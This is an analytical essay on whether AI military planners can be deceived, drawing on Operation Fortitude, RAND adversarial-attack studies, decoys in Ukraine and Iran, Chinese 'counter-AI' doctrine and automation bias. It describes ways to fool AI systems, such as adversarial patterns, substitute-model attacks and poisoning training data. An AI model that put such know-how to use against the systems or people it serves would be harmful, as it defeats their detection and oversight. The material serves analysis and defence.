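Designers have to make sure that an AI planner remembers where an object has been when its label changes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, draws a lesson for military systems from the accident investigators' findings. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time it treated her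 as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a record of every object's movements, whatever its current label. An AI planner that relabelled a division every week and dropped its history could miss a slow build-up in the same way.

An AI planner also has no career to protect, so unlike Garbo's German controllers, it would lose nothing by reporting that its best agent was a fraud. The officers who recruited the agent would still have something to lose, and they might decide which reports the planner receives.

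### Patton's army group today

In 1944 the Germans had little besides radio intercepts, a few aerial photographs and the double agents' reports. A fictitious army group would now have to look real in many more sources of intelligence. If it supposedly had 200,000 soldiers, each eating roughly two kilograms of food a day, it would need 400 tonnes of food daily, or 40 ten-tonne lorry loads, in addition to fuel.

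| Channel | What a real army group shows | How a deceiver might imitate it | What might not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | thousands of vehicles that come and go | inflatable vehicles, some with moving parts | vehicles that leave no tracks and never need repair |
| Radar images | echoes from metal, at night and through cloud | reflectors | echoes where the photographs show nothing |
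| Infrared | warm engines, kitchens and tents | heaters | heat that no fuel delivery explains |
| Radio | traffic among hundreds of headquarters | scripted or computer-generated traffic | the same few voices in many places |
| Telephones | soldiers' private phones | a ban on phones, or a stock of spare ones | phones that never go home on leave |
| Commercial records | food, fuel, rail freight and rented buildings | real contracts with local suppliers | full barracks in a town where bread sales haven't risen |

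Many of the decoys are already on sale. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese firms that market camouflage against radar, infrared and cameras, as well as full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. It is harder to keep all the false evidence consistent. A heater used to fake a heat signature needs fuel, which a lorry has to deliver, and the lorry's driver carries a phone that can also be tracked. Past a certain size, imitating an army group's supplies may cost at least as much as supplying a real one.

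*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports that RAID's deception module weighed what the enemy would give up to carry out a ruse against what he would gain from it. An AI planner could apply the same test to a force it suspects is fake. If faking the force would take nearly as many resources as raising it, the force is probably real.

Checks that are too strict make a planner reject real divisions. Suppose that a phantom division has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent checks. It passes all five about one time in three. Real divisions also fail sometimes, because of cloud or a lost record. If they pass each check 95 per cent of the time, a planner that required all five would reject nearly a quarter of them. Given the 50 real divisions and 30 phantoms of 1944, it would accept about 39 real ones and 10 phantoms. Its total of 49 would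 be almost exactly right, although a fifth of those divisions wouldn't exist. A better planner would lower the probability that a division is real after each failed check instead of rejecting it outright.

The planner also has to get the data. A government can ban soldiers' phones and ask satellite companies to withhold images, and the resulting gaps look the same whether or not the army they hide is real.

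Consistency checks are good at exposing forces that don't exist, but much less useful for revealing what real forces are meant to do. Patton's army group included real formations in south-eastern England, and a check of their supplies would have confirmed that they were there without exposing the false claim that they were going to Calais.

### Fooling a classifier in the field

All these checks depend on software that labels sensor data correctly. Researchers have repeatedly fooled such software by computing a pattern that exploits its errors. In a well-known case, a program identified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. To find out how practical this would be in war, Zhang and colleagues tested ways of hiding a target. They left decoys for later work.

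Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through high desert and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet, with printed patterns on the vehicle and beside its route. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three programs that searched the footage. When they added the patterns to stored images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer see them clearly. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which rules out anything that moves.

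By one calculation, a pattern that hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames would still leave it visible about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so the detector would probably miss the vehicle for many frames in a row, leaving longer gaps between sightings.

Simple methods sometimes defeated AI systems better than sophisticated ones. A program that identifies speakers was right about 82 per cent of the time on Mandarin recordings. The most advanced attack lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent, while reducing the quality of the recording lowered it to 32 per cent. An AI planner that relied on recognising the same few voices at many headquarters might therefore fail just because the recordings were poor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed patterns for hiding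 objects are less of a danger to American forces than academic research implies. But an AI planner is still vulnerable to nets, dummies and bad radio reception, as military staffs have always been.

### Teaching every copy

Once engineers know about a ruse, they can train software to recognise it. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a radar program's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the program on examples with reflectors raised the score to 56. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an attack works only until somebody discovers it. They expect engineers to need days or weeks to develop a fix and hours to distribute it, while training people takes weeks.

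In 1944, German staffs still had some of Operation Cockade's invented units in their files a year after that operation failed. An army with a shared system would have an advantage over them, because once one headquarters found out that a unit was fictitious, the system could delete it everywhere the same day.

People can learn from a ruse only after someone discovers it, and Zhang and colleagues say that how long this takes depends partly on luck. Decoys are often discovered because a pilot who bombs one may see that it was made of wood. A phantom division that never fights leaves no such evidence. The Germans still trusted Garbo enough to decorate him nearly eight weeks after D-Day, so they could not learn from the deception while it still mattered.

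Retraining a planner on known ruses can also protect it against only those ruses. Retrained versions of the Go program KataGo withstood the attack they were trained against but lost to new ones. An enemy might even deliberately let the planner's owners discover a ruse. If each captured dummy had a particular radio fault, the retrained software might dismiss a real unit with the same fault as a dummy.

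### How does the deceiver know it is working?

The Allies could learn what the Germans believed by reading their messages and the Japanese ambassador's reports of what Hitler told him. An AI planner's estimate, by contrast, is a set of numbers on a classified network. A deceiver who can't get into the network has to infer the estimate from what the enemy does next, such as where it flies drones and which divisions it moves. This evidence arrives late, and it is ambiguous because the commander may have overruled the planner.

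Software is more consistent than people, which can make an AI planner easier to deceive. Given the same reports and settings, it will usually produce a similar estimate, so a deceiver with a copy can rehearse a whole deception story against it. The Allies could not rehearse Operation Fortitude against Hitler in this way.

A deceiver who has no copy of the planner can build a substitute and practise on that. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on an image classifier, keeping the design and training data secret gave little protection against this method. The classifier was right 73 per cent of the time before it was attacked. An attacker who knew everything about it reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one who had neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 per cent by practising on a substitute.

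That test used a small program that sorted tiny pictures into ten categories, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case. A substitute for an AI planner would be much harder to build. The deceiver would have to guess the planner's prior and its users' instructions. He would also need the reports the planner receives through every other channel, including those he doesn't know exist. And he couldn't use the substitute to find out whether the enemy had picked up his signals.

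A machine's beliefs are probably harder to observe than a human staff's but easier to predict. A deceiver with a good copy of the machine may need little feedback, which makes the Soviet claim that reflexive control can work without feedback more plausible against machines than it was against people. Without a good copy, he is worse off than the Allies were. A headquarters that has seen through a phantom army can also mislead a deceiver who judges by behaviour, by leaving its reserves in place for a few days as though it still believed the army was real.

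### Why hiding may still win

Geist and Blumenthal argued in 2019 that AI would help those who hide more than those who search. They were responding to many earlier predictions that technology would reveal everything. At the turn of the century, Admiral Bill Owens expected that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". A later essay in *Foreign Affairs* predicted that new sensors would leave "nowhere to hide".

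According to Geist and Blumenthal, a hider has full data on his own forces, so he can model how they appear to a sensor and train software to imitate that appearance. But a searcher has to train his software on noisy and incomplete data, some of which the enemy may have planted.

AI can also automate the fabrication. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes while another tries to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves against the other. The method is known for generating photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce convincing signals from nonexistent weapons. Software that detects fakes has to learn what genuine signals look like, and the hider can interfere with that by adding traces of fakery to his real radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans such deception automatically a "fog of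 war machine".

Their argument is strongest for radio and other signals that a computer can generate entirely. It is weaker for physical objects, as the printed patterns on the Jeep showed. The hider also knows less than they suggest. He knows where his tanks are, but not which suppliers' records the enemy has bought or how the enemy's software weighs them. A network trained in this way learns to beat the detector its designers built, which may differ from the enemy's.

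Geist and six RAND colleagues returned to the subject in a report they call preliminary, which covers four military competitions, including hiding against finding (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they ask what happens to warfare if AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. They expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, even though removing that bottleneck seems to favour the searcher, who has the most data to analyse.

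Even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. Data fusion is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to solve every large case in a reasonable time. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair twenty blips from one sensor with twenty from another, but a standard method can still find the best pairing quickly. With a third sensor, no known method can guarantee this, and every decoy adds more blips.

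NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and approximate methods often get close to the right answer. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a deceiver could look for cases where the approximations fail. Finding those cases may also be computationally very hard, and Geist and Blumenthal give no example of anyone doing it against a working military system.

The fog of war machine in the RAND report would run swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic, and time real movements for the gaps between satellite passes. It would also occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. ScienceBlog describes the aim as a needle-in-a-haystack problem that overwhelms the searcher's AI. This is ambiguity-increasing deception, and the argument for it doesn't show that a machine could make an AI planner certain of the wrong coast. The report, as quoted in MIT Security Studies Program's *Burdette* (2026), still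 recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI for deception. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) raises the legal question of who is responsible if a fog of war machine leads the enemy to strike civilians.

There is a good case that dense sensing will make objects harder to hide, but this may not end surprise. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper for the Australian Defence College, argues that AI is better and much faster than people at finding things in cluttered surroundings. Layton also thinks that an enemy can fool AI in various ways, and sums up its main military use for the next few years as "find and fool". Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book on AI and military power, expects a more transparent battlefield on which forces struggle to hide, but concludes that this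 will make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable.

Similar promises in the past are also a reason for doubt. War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* recalls that "network-centric warfare" was meant to give American forces a shared view of the battlefield, but one commentator thought it had replaced the fog of war with a "fog of systems". Csernatoni (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI can process sensor data faster than any human but thinks some uncertainty in war cannot be reduced.

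### When each side is right

An AI planner is harder to deceive when the deception story involves many people and vehicles, because real ones would have to eat, burn fuel and move. The planner also needs a source of information that the enemy doesn't control, and enough time for contradictions to build up. Its own front-line units may be one such source. The RAND team expects them to keep knowing things that headquarters doesn't, however good the AI becomes. A planner that recommends an attack as soon as the picture looks favourable, like the unsuspecting commander in Kuhle's model, doesn't leave time for those contradictions to appear.

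The argument in the deceiver's favour holds when he can generate most of the false evidence by computer, when he is lying only about the purpose of real forces, or when he only needs to create doubt. War on the Rocks suggests that a theatre-wide plan like Operation Bodyguard, which kept Hitler guessing between France, Norway and the Balkans, could still protect forces and supply lines. The deceiver would need several threats that the planner can't rule out, but none of them would have to be convincing.

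Fortitude depended on both kinds of lie. An AI planner with today's sensors would have had a good chance of finding that 30 of the 80 divisions weren't there. But under the losses assumed earlier, a 25 per cent chance of a landing at Calais was enough to justify holding the reserves there. In the first days after D-Day, most of the 50 real divisions were still in England, so even a planner with the right count could reasonably have kept the reserves at Calais. By July, about half of those divisions were in Normandy, and the planner would have had much less reason to hold the reserves back.

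## What do recent wars and exercises show?

A decoy can fool a sensor, a classifier, a human analyst, or several of these at once, and war reports seldom make clear which. A dummy missile launcher may only return a convincing radar echo. A classifier may also mislabel it, or the analyst who checks the label may believe it is real. To deceive an AI planner, the decoy would have to change the planner's estimate of what the enemy will do next, and no public account of a recent war seems to describe that. The accounts describe many tricks used against sensors and some used against human staffs, and they include a few claims about classifiers that are hard to check.

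### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones into Ukraine alongside armed ones. The foam-bodied Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar beams back towards their source, so a cheap decoy gives nearly the same echo as an armed Shahed. In War on the Rocks, Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, cites press reports that decoys make up half of the drones in these attacks. He writes that each costs less than 10,000 dollars, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million.

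These drones deceive the radar, but they don't have to deceive anyone's judgement. A Ukrainian officer can know that half of the approaching drones are harmless without knowing which half. Let $q$ be the share of drones that are armed, $D$ the damage an armed one would do, and $c$ the cost of an interceptor. Firing at every drone is worthwhile whenever

$$q\,D > c$$

If half the drones are armed and a missile costs 500,000 dollars, it makes sense to fire at every drone when an armed one would do more than a million dollars' worth of damage. Even a planner with an accurate estimate of the proportion of decoys would fire at them all, spending a million dollars on missiles for each armed drone it stopped, twice as much as without the decoys.

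Cheaper weapons change this calculation more than better estimates do. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500. Even if a crew uses three on one decoy, it spends $7,500 on a target that may have cost Russia nearly $10,000. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

On the ground, prices favour the side attacking the decoys. A good inflatable tank costs between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars, while a small attack drone now costs about 400 dollars without its explosives and special sensors. The enemy could therefore buy at least 25 drones for the price of one inflatable tank. Against drones, the tank is worth its price only if it saves a real vehicle or opens a route for an attack. It is a bargain if it draws a Javelin missile, for which the Pentagon paid about 217,000 dollars in 2021. Maurin would like to see radio emitters that cost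 a fraction of 400 dollars, but he has found no record of anyone using them.

Maurin also wants deception to target the enemy's whole automated chain, from sensors to decisions. A decoy with a new signature might briefly fool a classifier, until the enemy retrained it on confirmed examples. After that, the decoy would still use up some of the classifier's capacity or the analysts' attention. He calls this effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", because outsiders can't see what an enemy's classifiers decide. This admission is more credible because he has a commercial interest in the idea.

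### From one trench to Operation Vivaldi

The deception Maurin did observe worked on people. On the night of 5 January 2025, he made a fake radio call near Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that his side planned to occupy the next day. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The Ukrainians now knew that the Russians held the position and were listening to their radio.

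Operation Vivaldi used similar methods with a whole army corps. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps kept this offensive in the Donetsk region secret for months before it became public on 15 September 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive*. The main objective of its third stage was Nove, a village on high ground that the Russians used as a hub. The corps commander, Andriy Biletsky, says in Interfax-Ukraine's *3rd Army Corps liberates 5 settlements in Vivaldi operation* that the Russians were convinced the main attack was coming along a different line, from Shandryholove to Zelena Dolyna. He says they used up their reserves in counter-attacks there and missed the real strike.

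According to Maurin, the corps prepared for this by first striking Russian electronic warfare systems and drone teams. The troops kept strict silence about the operation. The deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, says that jammers and direction finders helped disrupt about 20,000 Russian drones. Meanwhile, a special unit used fake signatures and stories to give the Russians a false picture of the battlefield.

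The jamming may have mattered as much as the fake signatures, because it removed channels that could have contradicted them. In Defense One's *Ukraine and the future of deception in war*, Ryan and Singer cite Jones' Lemma, named after one of Churchill's wartime scientists, which holds that a target is more likely to believe a deception if the deceiver controls more of the target's channels. A deceiver can increase its share by adding false channels or closing true ones.

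As far as anyone has reported, the target was a human staff. Almost all the evidence comes from the winning side. The corps claimed 51 square kilometres for the third stage and 176 for the operation up to then. By early November the total had reached 277. The Ukrainian reports differ in places. Interfax-Ukraine gives 2,000 Russian losses, while Zaikova's *Ukrainian military regains another 51 km² of territory* gives 2,000 Russian deaths. No Russian account has confirmed what the Russian commanders believed, and they could have fought hard near Zelena Dolyna for reasons unrelated to the deception.

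### Kursk, where Russia was meant to do nothing

Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 was closer to a strategic deception. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) analyses it by what the Ukrainians wanted the Russians to see, think and do. They wanted the Russians to do nothing, and in particular not to reinforce a weakly held border, so the Russians had to think Ukraine couldn't mount an offensive in 2024.

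The Ukrainians spread word that they could not attack before 2025. Only a handful of senior officers knew the plan. Units moved towards the border, supposedly to train or exchange equipment, and earlier raids in the area gave the Russians another innocent explanation for troops there. Once the attack began, jamming and air defences kept Russian headquarters from seeing what was happening.

Small Wars Journal attributes part of the success to Putin's hubris, a weakness that a machine wouldn't share. But Ukraine was short of ammunition and losing ground in the Donbas that summer. An AI planner with the same reports would have had good reason to think an invasion of Russia unlikely, and it would have received several harmless explanations for each troop movement. It might still have done better than the Russian staff if it had kept considering an invasion and updated its probability with each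 new unit near the border. Nobody has tested this, although someone could try to reconstruct the reports.

### Real aircraft in misleading places

In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers flew east from Missouri to strike Iran's nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that other bombers had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy, and that very few people knew of the plan. Amateur plane-spotters noticed the western group, and news outlets reported that it seemed to be heading for Guam, which made a strike on Iran that night seem less likely.

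This deception used genuine aircraft, so every sensor that detected them gave correct readings. It was aimed at the people in Tehran who had to guess when an attack would come. An AI planner that followed the same flight data would have had accurate positions for the western bombers but none for the others. But the United States has only about twenty B-2s, and a planner that kept count of the fleet could have flagged the rest as unaccounted for.

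The decoy group's effect is hard to judge. Iran's fighters didn't take off, and Caine said its missile batteries apparently never detected the bombers. But the B-2 is a stealth aircraft, and Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for more than a week, so the strike might well have gone the same way even if no decoys had flown west.

The United States and Israel used parked aircraft in a similar way before they attacked Iran in February 2026. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026) that American warplanes were parked in southern Israel to distract the Iranians while Israeli jets prepared to take off from Ramat David in the north. On the night of the attack, Israeli generals did not park their cars in their usual places at headquarters in Tel Aviv.

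In this case, Iran may have seen the misleading signal in satellite images labelled by AI. NPR suggests that Iran was perhaps watching through Chinese satellite images. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, the Shanghai company MizarVision published free images of American forces with AI-generated labels, and Iran reportedly used them for targeting. If Iranian officers looked at labelled images of the planes in southern Israel, the labels were probably correct, and the officers themselves would have drawn any false conclusion about where the attack would start. There is no public evidence of what they concluded or whether the parked planes influenced them.

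### Decoys in the Iran war

Decoys and AI-assisted targeting were both widely used in the war in Iran, so it is the obvious place to look for cases where decoys fooled such targeting. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick targets. However, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned early in the war that it was unclear exactly how American forces were using the system.

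Iran set up many dummy missile launchers. Five weeks into the war, when the Pentagon claimed to have hit more than 11,000 targets, the *New York Times* reported from American intelligence assessments that decoys and underground shelters were helping Iran preserve its missile force. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* and the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk both relay this report. According to Shorouk, American officials couldn't tell how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real, and they had no accurate count of Iran's launchers from before the war.

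These two gaps make each other worse. If Iran started with $N$ launchers, and American forces hit $K$ objects that looked like launchers, of which a share $f$ were dummies, the number left is

$$R = N - (1-f)\,K$$

Suppose that American forces hit exactly 250 such objects. If Iran started with 300 launchers and none of the 250 was a dummy, 50 are left, or 17 per cent. If it started with 500 and 40 per cent were dummies, 350 are left, or 70 per cent. Software that counted every wreck perfectly would not narrow this range unless it could also tell real wrecks from false ones. (Iran also dug out and reused some launchers, which the formula leaves out.)

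The actual estimates varied almost as much. The White House said in the spring that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 per cent, while CNN reported that about half the launchers remained. By May, American intelligence put the surviving share of mobile launchers at about 75 per cent, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. The number of surviving launchers mattered to campaign planners because it affected whether to keep bombing. Some Western officials thought another two or three weeks of strikes would be enough, but others thought that was optimistic.

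Decoys were only one cause of the uncertainty. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports that Iran had scattered its launchers across the country before the war and kept moving them. NATO had similar trouble counting wrecked tanks after Kosovo, long before Maven. The Iranian decoys misled sensors and left human analysts unsure, but no public report seems to connect them with an error by Maven. Some decoys probably passed through the software on their way to a target list, but it isn't public whether the software labelled them as real or an analyst added them.

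On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. It is the war's best-documented targeting error, and it didn't involve deception. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. The database still listed the building as part of a naval facility. The Germans had made a similar mistake, which the Allies exploited, when they kept listing the 9th Armoured Division after the British disbanded it. An enemy who learned which entries in a target database were out of date could exploit them without inventing much false information.

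Other Iranian claims are even weaker. VietNamNet's *Iran tiết lộ chiêu thức mới nhằm đánh lừa máy bay Mỹ* reports that, according to an Iranian news agency, the air force moved its fighters underground and painted pictures of aircraft on the tarmac for the Americans to bomb. The video offered as support shows a painting still intact after a reported attack, so it doesn't prove that anyone aimed at the painting.

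Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* describes a deception aimed at the public. The *Tehran Times* published a fake satellite photograph of a destroyed American radar, made by altering a year-old picture of Bahrain with Google's Gemini. Independent experts quickly exposed it by comparing it with older images. An AI planner with an archive of satellite pictures could make that kind of comparison for each new image.

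The Americans used decoys too. In September 2026, wreckage in the region gave the clearest evidence yet that they were flying the ADM-160, a small air-launched decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar, according to *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). Newdick and Rogoway connect the decoy's use with efforts to keep watch on Iran's damaged air defences. The decoy deceives a radar and its crew, who reveal their position if they track it or open fire.

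### China's "counter-AI" warfare

The Chinese military has gone further than most in treating an enemy's AI as a target in itself. Singer and Graham summarise a May 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, which divides the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and recommends attacking all three at once.

- **Data.** Troops change how a vehicle looks to radar, cameras and heat sensors, or imitate another vehicle down to its engine vibration. They also try to get junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data.
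- **Algorithms.** They look for inputs that confuse the enemy's software or send it on fruitless searches, and they manoeuvre in ways that don't fit the patterns it learned.
- **Computing power.** They destroy data centres and communication links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that processing it ties up the enemy's computers.

Much of this isn't deception. Bombing a data centre stops a planner from working, and corrupting its training data is closer to sabotage. The disguised vehicles and fake signals are deception, but their immediate target is a sensor or a classifier.

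Attacking algorithms comes closest to deceiving an AI planner. Chinese military commentators advise testing how an enemy's algorithms reach their decisions before trying to defeat them, advice that also follows from Lefebvre's theory. But their stated aim is to make the enemy's systems misidentify targets, and they don't explain how a series of misidentified vehicles would mislead a planner about where the main attack will come.

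In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment trained with a mixture of real and fake targets. In 2024, Chinese researchers proposed a way for unmanned submarines to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship, so China is also preparing its own machines to resist deception.

### Phantom guns at Zhurihe

In a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue force spent one night firing wave after wave at the Red force's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue's units began moving to avoid the expected return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its artillery. Red had set out decoy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had led it to fire at these false targets,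 which revealed where its guns were.

This is the Red commander's account, as Singer and Graham report it, and he had reason to credit his own trick. He deceived sensors, the officers who ordered the fire, and apparently targeting software. It is unclear what the software contributed, because a human staff with the same images might have fired at the same decoys. Only a second run without the software could show the difference. The RAID experiments made that kind of comparison, but the public account of Zhurihe doesn't include one.

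Red also belonged to the same army as Blue, so it could probably learn a good deal about Blue's sensors and software, which a wartime deceiver might not be able to do. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when the deceiver knows the targeting system well than of how often such a trick would work against a foreign system.

### Telephones with routines

American programmes also target automated analysis. Military Times reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon asked small companies to design devices that imitate the mobile phones of fictitious people. Phones reveal their location and identity even when nobody is making a call. With enough of this data, an enemy can learn a headquarters' daily routine, then notice when an important visitor arrives or when the phones go quiet before a mission.

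Each device would imitate at least two people and eventually four or more. It would weigh less than two pounds (about 900 grams) and run for up to 36 hours. The false phones would have to show "realistic patterns of life". They must first defeat basic traffic analysis, and the eventual goal is to defeat advanced AI that tracks behaviour. Companies would first produce a design and algorithms, then a prototype, and finally the finished devices with software to manage them.

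These devices might suit a small headquarters better than a phantom army group. An army group of 200,000 soldiers, with one phone each and four phones per device, would need 50,000 devices, and each would have to be recharged every day and a half.

The request is evidence of what the Pentagon thinks enemies can do, but not of what works. It describes the target as automated network analysis, which uses phone records to work out who is where. An AI planner might use the results, but only alongside other information.

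### Drones as bait

The US Army's plans for deceptive drones are at an even earlier stage. On 12 October 2026 Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, described how his troops might break through a minefield. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) and The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* both cover his talk. Cheap drones would fly towards the enemy to make them switch on their radars and jammers, revealing where these were. Ground robots with radio emitters would then imitate preparations for a breach at one point while the real breach took place at another.

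The drones are meant to provoke radar and jammer operators. The robots have a more ambitious purpose. Price wants them to draw away the enemy's "eyes, resources, and time", which means influencing whoever decides where the defenders go. That could be an officer or, one day, an AI planner at brigade level. Price was describing concepts, not a programme with a budget or a named product. When someone asked whether Operation Vivaldi had shaped his ideas, he said he was no expert on it.

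### From a battery to a campaign

An AI planner on the losing side of these operations would have had to answer quite different questions, and some of the deceptions would have been barely relevant to it.

| Case | Whom or what the deceiver tried to mislead | What a campaign planner would have had to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russian decoy drones | radars | nothing, because firing at decoys can be the right choice |
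| Operation Vivaldi | Russian commanders | which line the corps would attack along |
| Kursk, 2024 | Russian leaders and staffs | whether Ukraine could attack at all that year |
| Midnight Hammer | Iranian leaders and air defence staffs | when the bombers would arrive |
| Iranian dummy launchers | sensors and American analysts | how many launchers Iran had left |
| Zhurihe | sensors, targeting software and the Blue staff | where Red's artillery was, for one night |

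Many of the tactical deceptions try to make the enemy do something immediately, such as fire a gun, switch on a radar or walk out of a bunker. The deceiver can see within minutes whether the deception has worked and try something else if it hasn't. In a campaign, the deceiver often wants the enemy to leave its reserves where they are, so there is much less evidence of whether the deception is working. Success with decoy guns therefore doesn't show that a deceiver could manage a false story for weeks.

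Small deceptions can still add up to a large one if they follow a pattern. Suppose an army has 100 guns in each of two sectors and adds 50 dummies in the north. A planner that accepts all the dummies as real counts 150 guns to 100 and has some reason to expect the main attack there. If its classifier rejects four dummies out of five, the count is 110 to 100, which is little evidence of where the attack will come. The share of dummies a classifier accepts therefore affects the campaign estimate, especially when the planner has no other information about the attack's location.

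Even in Iran, the largest known use of AI in targeting, a deceiver who wanted to change the American campaign plan would have had to persuade people. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told *Newsweek* that the targeting systems mostly generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Maven's role did not include deciding what to do next.

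Someone may have deceived an AI planner without the public hearing about it. The planner's owner might not have noticed, or might have kept it secret, and the deceiver might not know that it worked. If such a deception had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the lack of reports would lower the odds that one had happened by only 10%. A better reason to doubt that one has happened is that no armed force has publicly said it relies on an AI planner to estimate where an enemy's main attack will come.

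## Does a human commander catch what the AI planner misses?

For now, a deceiver has to mislead the commander as well as any AI planner the commander uses. How much harder this is depends mainly on whether the commander has information that the planner lacks.

### What the deceiver has to achieve

A deceiver facing a human staff with no AI planner has to persuade the intelligence officers and then the commander, as the Allies did in 1944. Any of them may have heard something that doesn't fit the story, but the deceiver can also exploit their hopes and rivalries.

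If a force carries out an AI planner's plan without review, a deceiver only has to shift the planner's estimate enough that it recommends the wrong order. The deceiver's story doesn't have to make sense to a person. Amateurs could see through the tricks that beat the Go program KataGo, but nobody was there to overrule its moves.

When a commander reviews a planner's advice, a deceiver can fool the planner and hope that the commander approves its plan, or persuade the commander to overrule a planner that is right. Suppose that in July 1944 a German planner had correctly reported that the Allies had too few divisions left in England for a second landing. Hitler had expected an attack at Calais all along and could have kept his reserves there anyway.

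### Two judgements or one

Suppose a planner and a commander each fall for 30 per cent of deceptions, and their mistakes are independent. Both then fall for the same deception 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and exactly one of them does 42 per cent of the time. The value of review depends on what happens in that 42 per cent. If the commander always follows his own judgement, he still acts on 30 per cent of the deceptions, and the planner has made no difference. The figure drops to 9 per cent only if the headquarters responds to each disagreement by looking for more evidence, and that evidence shows which of them is right.

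A headquarters that stops to check whenever the planner or the commander doubts a warning will delay its response to some true ones. If each independently doubts 20 per cent of true warnings, the headquarters will hesitate over 36 per cent of them.

The commander's judgement also has to be separate from the planner's. If he sees only the planner's summary, he will probably believe whatever the planner believes. Let $f$ be the share of deceptions that each would fall for separately, and $s$ the share of cases in which the commander has only the summary. Both then fall for the deception with probability

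$$f\,[\,s + (1-s)\,f\,]$$

| Cases in which the commander sees only the summary | Both fall for the deception, if $f$ = 30% |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Half | 19.5% |
| Nine in ten | 27.9% |
| All | 30% |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect people to check less when a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation, as a summary for a busy commander usually does. Reading the original reports could help the commander catch the planner's misreadings, but if the deceiver wrote those reports, the commander would need separate evidence. An officer who read Garbo's messages in full would have been as wrong as one who read a summary.

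### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

Both tendencies have led to deaths. In 2003 faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because crews relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme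 stress.

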